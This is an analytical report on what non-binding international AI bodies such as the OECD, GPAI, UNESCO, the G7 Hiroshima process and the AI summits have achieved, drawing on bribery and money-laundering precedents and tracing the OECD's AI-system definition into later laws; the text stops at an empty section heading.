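# What Non-Binding International AI Bodies Have Accomplished

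## The bodies and how to judge them

Non-binding international AI bodies are the organisations, partnerships and recurring meetings through which governments agree on principles, recommendations and promises about artificial intelligence (AI). These agreements commit governments politically but not legally, and scholars call them soft law. Governments have made soft law on AI since 2019, and five bodies or processes account for much of it.

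The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, acted first. Its ministers adopted the OECD AI Principles on 22 May 2019 as part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which pairs five principles for trustworthy AI, such as transparency and accountability, with five policies for governments. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in June 2020. It brings officials together with outside experts, and since July 2024 it has formed one partnership with the OECD's AI work.

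In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the much longer *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which covers eleven policy areas, including data and health. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. Its products include a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. JD Supra's *AI Watch* lists the process among the initiatives to which the OECD principles contributed. The AI summit series also began in 2023, at Bletchley Park in England. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have hosted since, and Geneva is due to host in June 2027.

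| Body | Founded | Members | Legal form | Secretariat | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | 42 countries at adoption; open to non-members of the OECD | Recommendation of the OECD Council | OECD staff | None for the text itself; a working party of governments oversees it |
| GPAI | June 2020 | 46 countries and the EU | Partnership that decides by consensus | OECD staff | One or more countries, chosen each year by the members |
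| UNESCO Recommendation | November 2021 | 193 member states at adoption | Recommendation of UNESCO's General Conference | UNESCO staff | None for the text itself |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 2023 | The seven G7 countries and the EU | Voluntary principles and code of conduct | None of its own; the OECD runs its reporting framework | The country that holds the G7 presidency that year |
| AI summit series | 2023 | No fixed membership; each host invites | Declarations and voluntary pledges | None permanent | The host country |

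AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the count of 42, and the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists GPAI's current membership. An adherent is a state that has formally accepted the OECD principles, whether or not it belongs to the OECD.

OECD staff serve three of the five bodies in the table, so the bodies are less separate than they look there. When GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, with Singapore and Korea as co-chairs, their statement, GPAI (2026), listed wider participation in the G7's reporting framework among their projects.

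The bodies differ in who keeps the work going between meetings. The OECD and UNESCO have permanent staff. GPAI uses the OECD's staff, and its members choose one or more countries each year to chair it. A steering group of governments and outside groups prepares the agendas and work programme, and the full membership decides on them. Under the concept note that GPAI (2024) approved for the merger, the chair also hosts the yearly meeting of ministers and normally pays for it. The summits have had little beyond a rotating host. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls them an "improvised sequence of summits" and treats hosting, the secretariat and the choice of participants as matters that still need a settled design.

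### Why none of them can compel a state

States take on legal duties towards one another mostly by agreement, usually through a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes a treaty as a written agreement, governed by international law, between states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, who intend it to create legal rights and duties. Many treaties also need ratification, in which a state confirms its consent to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. Once a state is bound, a breach is a legal wrong that the other parties can protest as such and can sometimes take to court.

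A declaration is usually not meant to create legal duties, and governments often choose the word so that they can announce aims without taking on obligations, as they did in the Rio Declaration of 1992. But some declarations are binding, such as the 1984 declaration by the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong, which was a treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, has been drafting guidance on how to tell binding agreements from non-binding ones. Its test is whether the participants meant to be bound, as Fife (2026) explains for the drafting committee in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. A clause denying legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not, though other clauses can contradict it.

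The governing organ of an existing organisation adopts a recommendation under powers in the organisation's founding treaty and addresses it to the members, who do not sign or ratify it. The OECD Council can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but in 2019 ministers chose a Recommendation for AI. The OECD classes Recommendations as "not legally binding" but as a political commitment, and expects adherents to do their best to follow them. UNESCO's members likewise recommended that states apply their text "on a voluntary basis". The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to carry out UNESCO's recommendations, but no court enforces such an obligation.

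Much of the wording would be hard to breach in any case. For example, the OECD's adherents agreed that governments "should consider" long-term public investment in AI research, and it would be difficult to prove that a government had not considered it.

The bodies rely on reporting and the attention of peers instead of enforcement. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee must report to the Council on how adherents are carrying out the Recommendation within five years of its last revision, in 2024, and at least every ten years after that. UNESCO offers states self-assessment methods and a list of monitoring mechanisms that they "may wish to consider". GPAI decides by consensus, so one objecting member can stop a decision. The G7's code is voluntary for the companies and other developers it addresses, and the summits have no members to expel.

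Governments mostly prefer non-binding agreements. The Commission's rapporteur on the subject notes in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) that such agreements are growing in number and that some states regard flexibility and informality as their core value. A treaty would not guarantee results either. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues, who concluded that treaties outside trade and finance have often missed their aims, and that drafters could improve them mainly by adding enforcement provisions. A body's legal form therefore does not show whether it has changed what anyone does.

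### Output, uptake and effect

People who praise or criticize these bodies often mix up different kinds of achievement, so it helps to distinguish output, uptake and effect. Output is what a body publishes, such as principles, reports, declarations and toolkits. Uptake is what governments or companies adopt from that output, such as a definition copied into a statute or a national strategy built on the principles. Effect is what those governments or companies then do that they would not have done otherwise.

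This report counts a government's vote for a text as part of the output. The UNESCO Recommendation is a good reason to apply this rule strictly. UNESCO's members agreed that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, but IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out at the time that some of those members were known to use it for mass surveillance.

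Researchers on environmental agreements use a similar scale. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* separates output, such as regulations, reports and meetings, from outcome, a change in the behaviour of the people concerned, and from impact, a change in the problem itself. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, some analysts call an agreement effective only if it solves the problem that prompted it, while others also count outputs and outcomes. For AI, a separate step for uptake is useful because so much of the visible response to these bodies consists of further documents. Effect, as defined above, does not include impact, because it is much harder to determine whether a declaration has reduced the harm AI does.

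Output is easy to check, and checking uptake mostly takes patient reading of statutes and strategies. Effect is harder to judge because it means comparing what a government did with the counterfactual, which is what it would have done had the body not existed and so never happened. Stokke's *Disaggregating International Regimes*, a study of how states govern the Barents Sea fisheries, makes the judgement more manageable by dividing the problem into what the parties know, what rules they make and how they behave. It also splits the counterfactual question into three parts.

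Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, went further and turned the comparison into a score, a method that *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* also sets out:

effectiveness = (actual policy − no-regime policy) ÷ (collective optimum − no-regime policy)

The no-regime policy is the counterfactual. The collective optimum is the policy with the lowest total cost to all the states, counting both the cost of acting and the damage from not acting. For example, if the countries around a polluted lake would have cut their emissions by 10% without an agreement but cut them by 20% under one, and the optimum is a 50% cut, the score is (20 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or 0.25. Ignoring the counterfactual would credit the agreement with the whole 20% cut, when it caused only half of it.

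AI policy cannot yet be scored this way. Governments have not agreed on an optimum for the lower half of the fraction, and the effect of a transparency rule or a new regulator is not measured in percentages. The subtraction in the upper half still applies, even when its result can only be a reasoned guess.

### One strategy, one year later

Verland, an invented state, endorses a set of international AI principles in May. The following May, its digital ministry publishes a national AI strategy. The minister's foreword cites the principles, the chapters use the same headings as the principles, and the government promises that public offices will tell people when an AI system has helped decide their case. The international body's secretariat adds Verland to its list of countries that have put the principles into practice.

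The principles are output, and Verland's use of their headings is uptake. The strategy alone does not show whether the principles had any effect. If the cabinet commissioned the strategy eight months before the endorsement and had already set aside the money, for example, Verland would have had an AI strategy even without the body.

The principles may still deserve credit for part of a policy that a government began drafting before it endorsed them. If the earlier draft has no promise to inform people, and officials remember adding one to match the principles, the promise is probably an effect of the principles. The effect is small if public offices never act on the promise.

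Comparison with similar countries that did not endorse the principles can help with the estimate. Suppose twenty states endorsed them and fourteen of those published strategies within two years, but so did eleven of twenty similar states that had not endorsed them. The secretariat might claim fourteen successes, but the comparison suggests that the principles led to only about three of the strategies.

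Even three could be too high or too low. States that endorse principles tend to be those whose officials already care about AI policy, and if that is why they published, the true number may be nearer zero. But anyone can read the principles, and if some of the eleven borrowed from them without endorsing them, the body also influenced the comparison group and three is too low.

Influence is also hard to judge because governments help write the principles they later endorse. The OECD's expert group of more than fifty people, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, included government members. A state that brings its own plans to the drafting will later seem to follow the principles unusually closely, even though most of the influence was from the state on the principles.

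### What each kind of evidence can reach

Researchers can establish uptake with some confidence by tracing wording from an international text into national laws and strategies. They can establish effect only when the wording is distinctive and earlier drafts survive for comparison.

States' reports about themselves cover many countries with little effort, but governments know what the body would like to hear. Bodies also assess themselves. When the OECD (2024) reviewed its own Recommendation after five years, it concluded that the text was "a significant and useful international reference" for national policymaking. That may well be right, but the OECD was judging its own work, and use as a reference is evidence of uptake rather than of effects.

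Compliance scores are more independent. Outside researchers grade each government +1, 0 or −1 on the promises it made at a G7 or G20 summit, so the results are comparable across countries and years. The grade reflects only whether the government kept its promise, so a government that promised what it was already doing can earn the same +1 as one that changed course.

Case histories are the most likely to show whether a body had an effect, because a researcher who follows one body or decision closely can establish the order of events and ask the people involved why they acted. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, an example from health policy, examines a non-binding World Health Organization code on hiring health workers from abroad. The researchers asked informants in four high-income countries directly about the code's effect. Four years after governments adopted it,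 most informants reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result, which matched the finding of an earlier round at eleven months. Insiders can misjudge what influenced their own governments, and four countries are a small sample. Still, the study tested for effect, which a count of countries with relevant policies would not have done.

Company audits, in which outsiders compare what AI developers have published with what they pledged, mainly measure uptake. They can measure more than that if the auditors know what a company was doing before its pledge. Joint scientific work, such as shared reports and tests that several governments run together, counts only as output until a government or developer uses the findings to make a decision.

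## Theory and precedent: what non-binding agreements can do

How much a non-binding agreement can achieve depends a good deal on what governments must do to follow it. Some agreements only need governments to make the same choice, such as using the same definition, and these tend to hold without enforcement. Others require each government to give up an advantage, and these usually last only if someone detects and penalizes cheating. Governments have built agreements of this harder kind on bribery and money laundering, starting in both cases with texts that had no legal force.

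### Why governments choose promises that do not bind

Large companies negotiating an important deal may sign a non-binding letter of intent along the way, but they normally finish with a contract that a court can enforce. Governments routinely leave their final agreements non-binding, and Guzman and Meyer (2010) set out to explain why in *International Soft Law*.

Governments choose non-binding agreements partly because a treaty takes longer to negotiate, many countries must ratify it, and each gives up some control over its own policy. A non-binding text avoids most of this. It also makes compromise easier, because governments that disagree about a strict rule can often agree on a looser one.

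Soft law also suits subjects that governments expect to understand better over time. The OECD could revise its AI principles in 2024 without any state having to ratify the change. Guzman and Meyer argue that a state that thinks a rule is outdated can also depart from it and try to bring the others along, and that the consequences are milder if the rule was never binding. Those milder consequences also help states that depart only to gain an advantage. Guzman and Meyer therefore expect governments to prefer soft law when the benefits of useful departures outweigh the harm from selfish ones.

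Their other main explanation is that the penalties for breaking a treaty are a net loss. When a company breaks a contract, the other company receives the damages, but when a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation or suffers retaliation, and nobody gains what it loses. Binding law therefore deters more violations but makes each remaining violation more wasteful. For promises that states will often break anyway, a weaker commitment can leave everyone better off.

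Soft law can prepare the way for hard law, but Shaffer and Pollack point out in *Hard v. Soft Law* that the two often work against each other. For example, a government that dislikes a binding rule made in one forum can support a looser text in another and then cite that text as the accepted standard.

### High compliance can mean that little was asked

In the early 1990s a group of scholars, whom their critics called the managerial school, reported that states mostly kept their international agreements and that punishment had little to do with it. When states did fall short, they said, the usual reasons were vague wording, weak administration or events outside the states' control, and the best remedies were discussion, technical help and more openness.

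Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, largely accepted that states comply with their agreements without much enforcement, but rejected the inference that enforcement matters little. They imagined a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals by 75%, hears no more mistakes at its concerts than in a neighbouring district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may only show that they agreed to something easy.

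The depth of cooperation is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deep agreement can still fail, and a shallow one can have perfect compliance but almost no effect.

Several famous treaties look shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on strategic weapons froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing number. The 1979 SALT II treaty would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and the parties broke it repeatedly. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than Japan had announced.

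Downs and colleagues admitted that some arms agreements around the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little enforcement. They doubted that these were good counterexamples, because the cuts were measured against the plans of a Soviet system that was collapsing. Their best evidence that deeper cooperation comes with stronger enforcement was from trade, where governments agreed to larger reductions in barriers while making retaliation against violators more automatic. They chose this small set of cases to make a point. But if their argument is even plausible, a compliance rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of what governments would have done without the agreement.

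### An illustration with two states

In this example, two states each decide whether to restrain a risky line of AI development or race ahead with it. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A gets 1 more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each. They would have gotten 3 each if both had restrained.

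If the two governments meet and promise restraint, the numbers in the table don't change. A government that fully believes the other's promise still gains 1 by racing.

Suppose instead that somebody detects racing with probability *p*, and that a state caught racing then bears a cost *c*. Racing now costs *p* × *c* on average, so restraint pays when

*p* × *c* > 1

With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 3, racing alone is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from restraint. If the chance of detection falls to 20%, the penalty has to exceed 5 to make restraint the better choice. If the only penalty is embarrassment, set at 0.5, racing alone is still better even when detection is certain.

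Two states that face the same choice every year can penalize cheating without a court, because each can respond to it by racing for a while. Suppose that both states respond to a detected year of racing by racing for the next two years, and that each values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's. The state that cheated loses 1 in each of those two years, which is worth about 1.85 today, so restraint is the better choice if the chance of detection is above 54%.

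Something like this happened with SALT II. The United States never ratified the treaty and announced in 1982 that it would not, but President Reagan promised to observe its limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Guzman and Meyer note that both sides did so for several years. Their compliance is less impressive because the limits left room for so much growth. Reciprocity is also harder to use among many states, because a state that responds to one cheater by racing harms all the others too.

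Deeper agreements need more enforcement. Suppose a stricter version of the deal gives each state 4 if both show restraint and still gives each 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets −1. The gain from mutual restraint doubles, from 1 to 2, but the temptation to race triples, from 1 to 3, so *p* × *c* must now exceed 3. Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of punishment could support a treaty that cut tariffs by 5%, and even the threat of permanently ending cooperation could support a cut of only about 37%.

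The same numbers show why governments might rationally decline to add penalties. In the original game with a 40% chance of detection, raising *c* from 1 to 2 raises the expected penalty for racing from 0.4 to 0.8, which is still below 1. Both states still race, and each is worse off by another 0.4.

In a pure coordination game, by contrast, announcing a choice is enough. Suppose two states must each choose definition X or Y of an AI system, and each gets 2 if the definitions match and 0 if they do not. Once both have announced X, a state that switches to Y loses 2, so nobody has to monitor or punish anything. Guzman and Meyer include coordination among their reasons for soft law, though they consider it the least important. Governments may still disagree at first about which definition to choose, because a state that has already written Y into its laws would rather not rewrite them.

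The game leaves out domestic politics. A promise can change a government's payoffs if voters, campaigners or its own officials know about it and care enough to hold the government to it. This may be the most realistic way for a declaration without penalties to have an effect.

### Bribery: from a recommendation to a convention

Spahn's *Implementing Global Anti-Bribery Norms* recounts that the United States was alone when it outlawed the bribery of foreign officials in the late 1970s. Elsewhere, bribes were often a normal business expense. Many countries even made them tax-deductible, according to OECD's *Taking bribery out of business*. This is a problem of restraint like the one in the first game, since a company gains most from bribery when its rivals stay honest.

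The OECD's rules against foreign bribery began as non-binding recommendations. Its Council adopted one on bribery in international business on 27 May 1994 and another in April 1996 against letting companies deduct bribes from tax. In 1997 it issued a revised recommendation, citing progress in carrying out the first. On 21 November 1997, three and a half years after the first recommendation, negotiators adopted the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997), which legally obliges its parties to make such bribery a crime and sets up a process for them to monitor one another. The convention came into force on 15 February 1999.

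The parties monitor one another's anti-bribery laws and enforcement through the Working Group on Bribery. They have also kept using soft law. In 2021 the OECD Council adopted a further Anti-Bribery Recommendation, which adds to the convention without amending it.

The convention is binding and its parties undergo regular peer review. Every party passed laws to carry it out, but Denler (2023) finds that only a handful of countries enforce them. Brewster describes the United States as the first mover, which used the size of its market to press other states to follow the rules.

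It is also unclear how much credit the 1994 recommendation deserves. It restarted negotiations at the OECD and gave them a text to build on. But American companies already had to obey a rule that their competitors did not, so the US government had a strong reason to want those competitors bound too and might have found another way to do it. *Values and Interests* (Abbott and Snidal 2002) argues that this kind of legalization can be understood only by considering moral conviction and self-interest together, and in this case both favored the same outcome.

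### Money laundering: non-binding standards and a public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets non-binding standards for stopping money laundering and the financing of terrorism. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, describes it as a 65-person body in Paris. It has about 40 members, but most other countries belong to regional bodies that have agreed to follow its standards.

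In a FATF evaluation, experts from other governments and organisations visit a country and rate its laws and how well they work. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing and gets some time to improve. If it does too little, FATF names it publicly. The milder "grey list" covers countries that have, in the words of FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), "committed to resolve swiftly the identified strategic deficiencies" on an agreed timetable. FATF also keeps a harsher list, which has mostly consisted of Iran and North Korea, and calls on other governments to act against the countries on it.

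Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks penalize countries on the grey list, even though the list itself requires no penalty. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers, and the list gives banks a simple way to decide which countries are risky. Banks then delay payments, charge more or withdraw. Local banks, which usually resist regulation, respond by pressing their own governments to comply.

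Morse's main evidence comes from tracking how soon listed and unlisted countries adopted a strong law against financing terrorism. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she said that about 20 countries had such laws in 2009, before FATF introduced the list in its present form, and more than 100 had them six years later. Five years after listing, almost all listed countries had adopted one, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries. Listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt, which probably refers to the chance in any given month, since the five-year figures differ only about fourfold. The countries that depended most on cross-border banking acted fastest, as her explanation would predict. Morse (2022) acknowledges in *The Bankers' Blacklist* that a few countries never changed their laws.

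The unlisted countries give some idea of what the listed ones would have done without being listed, but the two groups differ. FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, and it gives each one a specific set of tasks along with the bad publicity. Some would have reformed without the publicity once they had a clear list of things to fix. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower than many listed countries, which suggests the listing itself mattered.

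Researchers disagree about how much listing hurts countries financially. Morse found that it reduced foreign banks' lending to listed countries, but gaps in the data limited the analysis to ten of them. When other researchers reran the analysis with all 47, the estimated drop shrank from about 14% to under 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no clear effect on investment or aid. Compliance specialists told them that banks consult dozens of lists and detailed files on individual clients, so a list of countries adds little.

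*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026) uses more frequent data and looks closely at the dates on which FATF published its decisions. It estimates that grey-listing cuts inflows of money by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP and that only 40 to 70% of the loss comes back after a country leaves the list. The newer design handles timing better, but I would not read either set of results as settling the size of the cost. The disagreement may matter little for the effect on laws, because a finance minister who expects the banks to leave has a reason to act whether or not they would. The *c* in the formula is therefore the cost that a government fears.

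FATF has a weaker record of changing practice than of changing laws. FATF's *Terrorist Financing* (2015) reviewed 194 jurisdictions and found that almost all had criminalised terrorist financing, including many whose laws would not have counted as strong in Morse's data. Nershi (2024) reports that 96% of states comply, or largely comply, with FATF's instruction to criminalise money laundering, while leaks and field experiments show that banks often fail to screen their customers. According to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Terrorist Financing Developments You Shouldn't Miss from FATF*, Algeria has left the grey list for the third time, which casts doubt on how long reforms last. Morse notes that terrorist attacks become fewer and less deadly after countries adopt strong laws, but does not claim that the laws are the cause.

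Listing also causes unintended harm. Banks find it easier to stop serving a small, poor country than to examine each customer there, and for a time no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru.

### What the AI bodies lack

The bribery and money-laundering rules called on governments to criminalize specific acts, and an outside examiner can read a country's statute to check whether it covers them. Most of the AI texts use clauses such as "should consider", which give an examiner nothing so definite to check.

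Both regimes also send people to check compliance, while the AI bodies rely mostly on self-reporting. None of the AI bodies grades countries against a pass mark and publishes the names of those that fail. In the terms of the game, *p* is low, and for many promises it is not clear what would count as breaking them.

The larger gap is in the consequences of not complying. The United States was willing to use its market to make other countries enforce the bribery rules, and banks had their own reasons to avoid countries on FATF's list. No bank or trading partner avoids a country because it has ignored UNESCO's Recommendation. The closest equivalent to American bribery law may be the European Union's AI Act, which applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, but it enforces the EU's own rules rather than those of the five bodies.

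The AI bodies' youth is a weaker excuse than it might seem. The OECD's first bribery recommendation led to a convention in under four years, but its AI principles are more than seven years old and no OECD convention has followed. The AI bodies are still young compared with FATF, which is more than thirty years old and took twenty years to arrive at its present list.

The precedents make non-binding agreements look more promising for AI than they should, because governments had little reason to cheat. Few governments want their banks to finance terrorists, and a new criminal law is easy to pass, so modest pressure could be enough. The same pressure would probably do much less where a government believes that restraint on AI would make it lose an economic or military lead.

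### What the record should show

If this reasoning is right, the AI bodies should have had the most influence where states mainly needed to make the same choice. Definitions, categories and reporting formats should have spread quickly, even to countries that never endorsed the texts that introduced them. Rules that put a country's own companies at a disadvantage should have spread much less, or only where a government already wanted them.

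Compliance scores for G7 and G20 promises on AI will probably be fairly high, and higher for vague promises than for demanding ones. A high score would be good evidence of influence only if governments had resisted the promise beforehand.

States are likely to report readily on strategies and committees, but less readily on whether anyone has followed a rule. Those that report late or not at all will probably face no penalty. Where the host changes every year, old promises are likely to fade faster, since a new host has little reason to check on promises made to the previous one.

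Companies will probably keep the easy parts of their pledges, such as publishing a policy, more reliably than the parts that could delay a product while competitors continue. Joint scientific work will probably do comparatively well, because researchers benefit from using the same methods and nobody has to give up a lead to take part.

The clearest evidence against this argument would be a few well-documented cases in which a government or company gave up something valuable because of a non-binding promise, when nobody was checking and nobody would have punished it for carrying on. Such cases would show that a promise can matter more than the game implies.

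## Tracing the OECD principles into laws and strategies

Lawmakers have had more than seven years to borrow from the OECD principles, longer than they have had with any other text from the five bodies. If definitions spread more easily than rules that burden a country, the difference should be visible in what lawmakers have borrowed.

Under the five principles, everyone who builds or operates AI should pursue benefits for people and the planet and respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. They should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge its output. They should also keep their systems robust, secure and safe, and be accountable for how the systems work. Under the five recommendations, governments should invest in research, support the data and computing that AI depends on, adapt their regulation, prepare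 workers and cooperate internationally. The text does not ban any use of AI or limit how capable a system may be.

The first 42 countries were the OECD's 36 members at the time and, as AIhub listed them, Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe noted that China and several EU states, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, had not signed. Five weeks later, at the June 2019 Osaka summit, leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles that repeated the OECD's wording. G20 members supported the five principles but only took note of the recommendations to governments. This gave the principles much wider political backing without making China or Russia adherents.

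At the end of 2023, 46 countries adhered to the Recommendation, eight of them not OECD members, according to the OECD (2024) report on its implementation. The EU brought the total to 47 by May 2024. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten non-members, which implies 48 countries and the EU. The OECD's own overview of the principles still lists 47 adherents.

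The OECD has revised the text of its AI principles twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system. In May 2024 it added provisions on misinformation, environmental sustainability and cooperation between regulators, and asked for mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. In *Evolving with innovation*, its article on the 2024 update, the OECD told readers to look for the principles "in forthcoming regulations". But three years before the OECD added the shutdown provision, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act already required that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it.

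### One definition, four texts

The definition of an AI system is the easiest part of the Recommendation to trace, because its wording is distinctive and drafts of the laws that use it survive. The definition also matters in practice because it determines which software a law covers.

The table compares the OECD's two versions with the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU.

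| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | "machine-based system" | Unchanged | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Working method | Not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
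| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Influence | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence" instead of "can influence" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As OECD 2019 | As OECD 2023 |
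| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | As OECD 2023 |

The AI Act's definition and the OECD's 2023 definition share 29 consecutive words, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The convention's only substantive change is to replace "can" with "may", which seems to make no practical difference. The AI Act's legislators changed more. They moved autonomy into the main sentence and kept a phrase from the 2019 version that the OECD had dropped. Their wording "may exhibit" also makes clear that a system can count as AI without learning after its release.

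In 2023, the OECD added "content" to its AI definition to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text or images. According to *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, a news article from the time, the OECD also dropped "human-defined" to allow for systems that learn new objectives.

### What the drafters said about their sources

The evidence that the Council of Europe borrowed from the OECD is about as strong as this method can provide. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated July, defined an AI system as an algorithmic system that uses methods derived from statistics or other mathematics to generate content or to help or replace human decision-makers. The OECD published its revised definition on 8 November. By the next draft, released on 18 December (Council of Europe, 2023), the same committee had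 replaced its own definition with the OECD's. In the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the drafters confirm that they took the definition from the November revision and give international harmonisation as a reason.

The drafters also wrote that the Bletchley Declaration and G7 leaders' statements on the Hiroshima process inspired the negotiations. This is weaker evidence, because they did not identify any provision that came from those texts.

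The OECD had a narrow effect on the convention. Without the revision, the treaty would still have defined AI, but probably in different words from the EU's. When the article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* appeared, the signatories included the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan, so the OECD's wording was in a treaty signed by governments with very different approaches to regulation.

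The EU also seems to have waited for the OECD. *OECD's Revised AI Definition* reported that EU negotiators had suspended talks on the definition until the OECD settled its own, and CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the EU was expected to use the result. The negotiators reached a deal on the whole AI Act a month after the OECD's vote. In recital 12, part of the act's explanatory preamble, the legislators wrote that the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations on AI. They did not name the OECD, but its work is the obvious match.

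Some of the new OECD wording had appeared first in EU drafts, which complicates this account. The Commission's 2021 proposal used "human-defined objectives", as the OECD had in 2019, but tied the definition to a list of techniques. The EU governments' version of December 2022 described a system that "infers" how to reach its objectives. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 already contained "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". The OECD says it replaced "real" with "physical" partly for "alignment with other international processes".

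The EU borrowed from the OECD's definition in 2021, and the OECD's 2023 text then matched EU drafts on several points. Parliament may have taken those phrases from drafts already circulating at the OECD, where the EU takes part in the work, so the published versions do not show who wrote them first. The definition is better described as a joint product of the two organisations than as an OECD rule that the EU adopted.

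Governments can also interpret the same words differently. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some simple statistical and data-processing software from the EU's definition, but a regulator elsewhere could reasonably include it. Interpretations may still converge. *AI Systems*, a glossary in a Council of Europe handbook, draws on the convention, the OECD's explanatory memorandum and the Commission's guidelines.

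### The definition in American and Asian laws

The US Congress used the OECD's definition before the EU did. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which organises federal AI research, repeats the main sentence of the 2019 version almost word for word, including the phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD removed in 2023. That year the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, adapted the 2019 definition for its voluntary guide to managing AI risk and acknowledged the source in a note.

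Some state laws use the newer version. Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs for "any explicit or implicit objective". It lists the outputs alphabetically, starting with "content". A 2025 Texas act uses the same unusual order, which suggests that its drafters copied another state's bill rather than the OECD's text. California's 2024 definition omits the list of outputs and refers to an "engineered or machine-based system", a phrase that also appears in the federal agency's guide. Some of the drafters of these state laws may never have read the OECD Recommendation.

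Asian countries have borrowed less consistently from the OECD's definition of an AI system. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines AI as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning and reasoning. Its separate definition of an AI system lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs that affect real and virtual environments, much as the OECD did in 2019, and includes the adaptiveness that the OECD added in 2023. Japan has adhered to the OECD principles since the beginning, but its 2025 AI law took little from the OECD's definition and describes technology that stands in for human cognition, reasoning and judgement. Vietnam was not among the adherents that the OECD listed at the end of 2023, but its 2025 law on the digital technology industry uses a definition very close to the EU's.

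The Vietnamese and Japanese cases fit the idea that choosing a definition is mainly a coordination problem. Japan's law imposes few duties on companies, so Japan gains less than Vietnam from matching its trading partners' definitions exactly.

### Did the same people write both?

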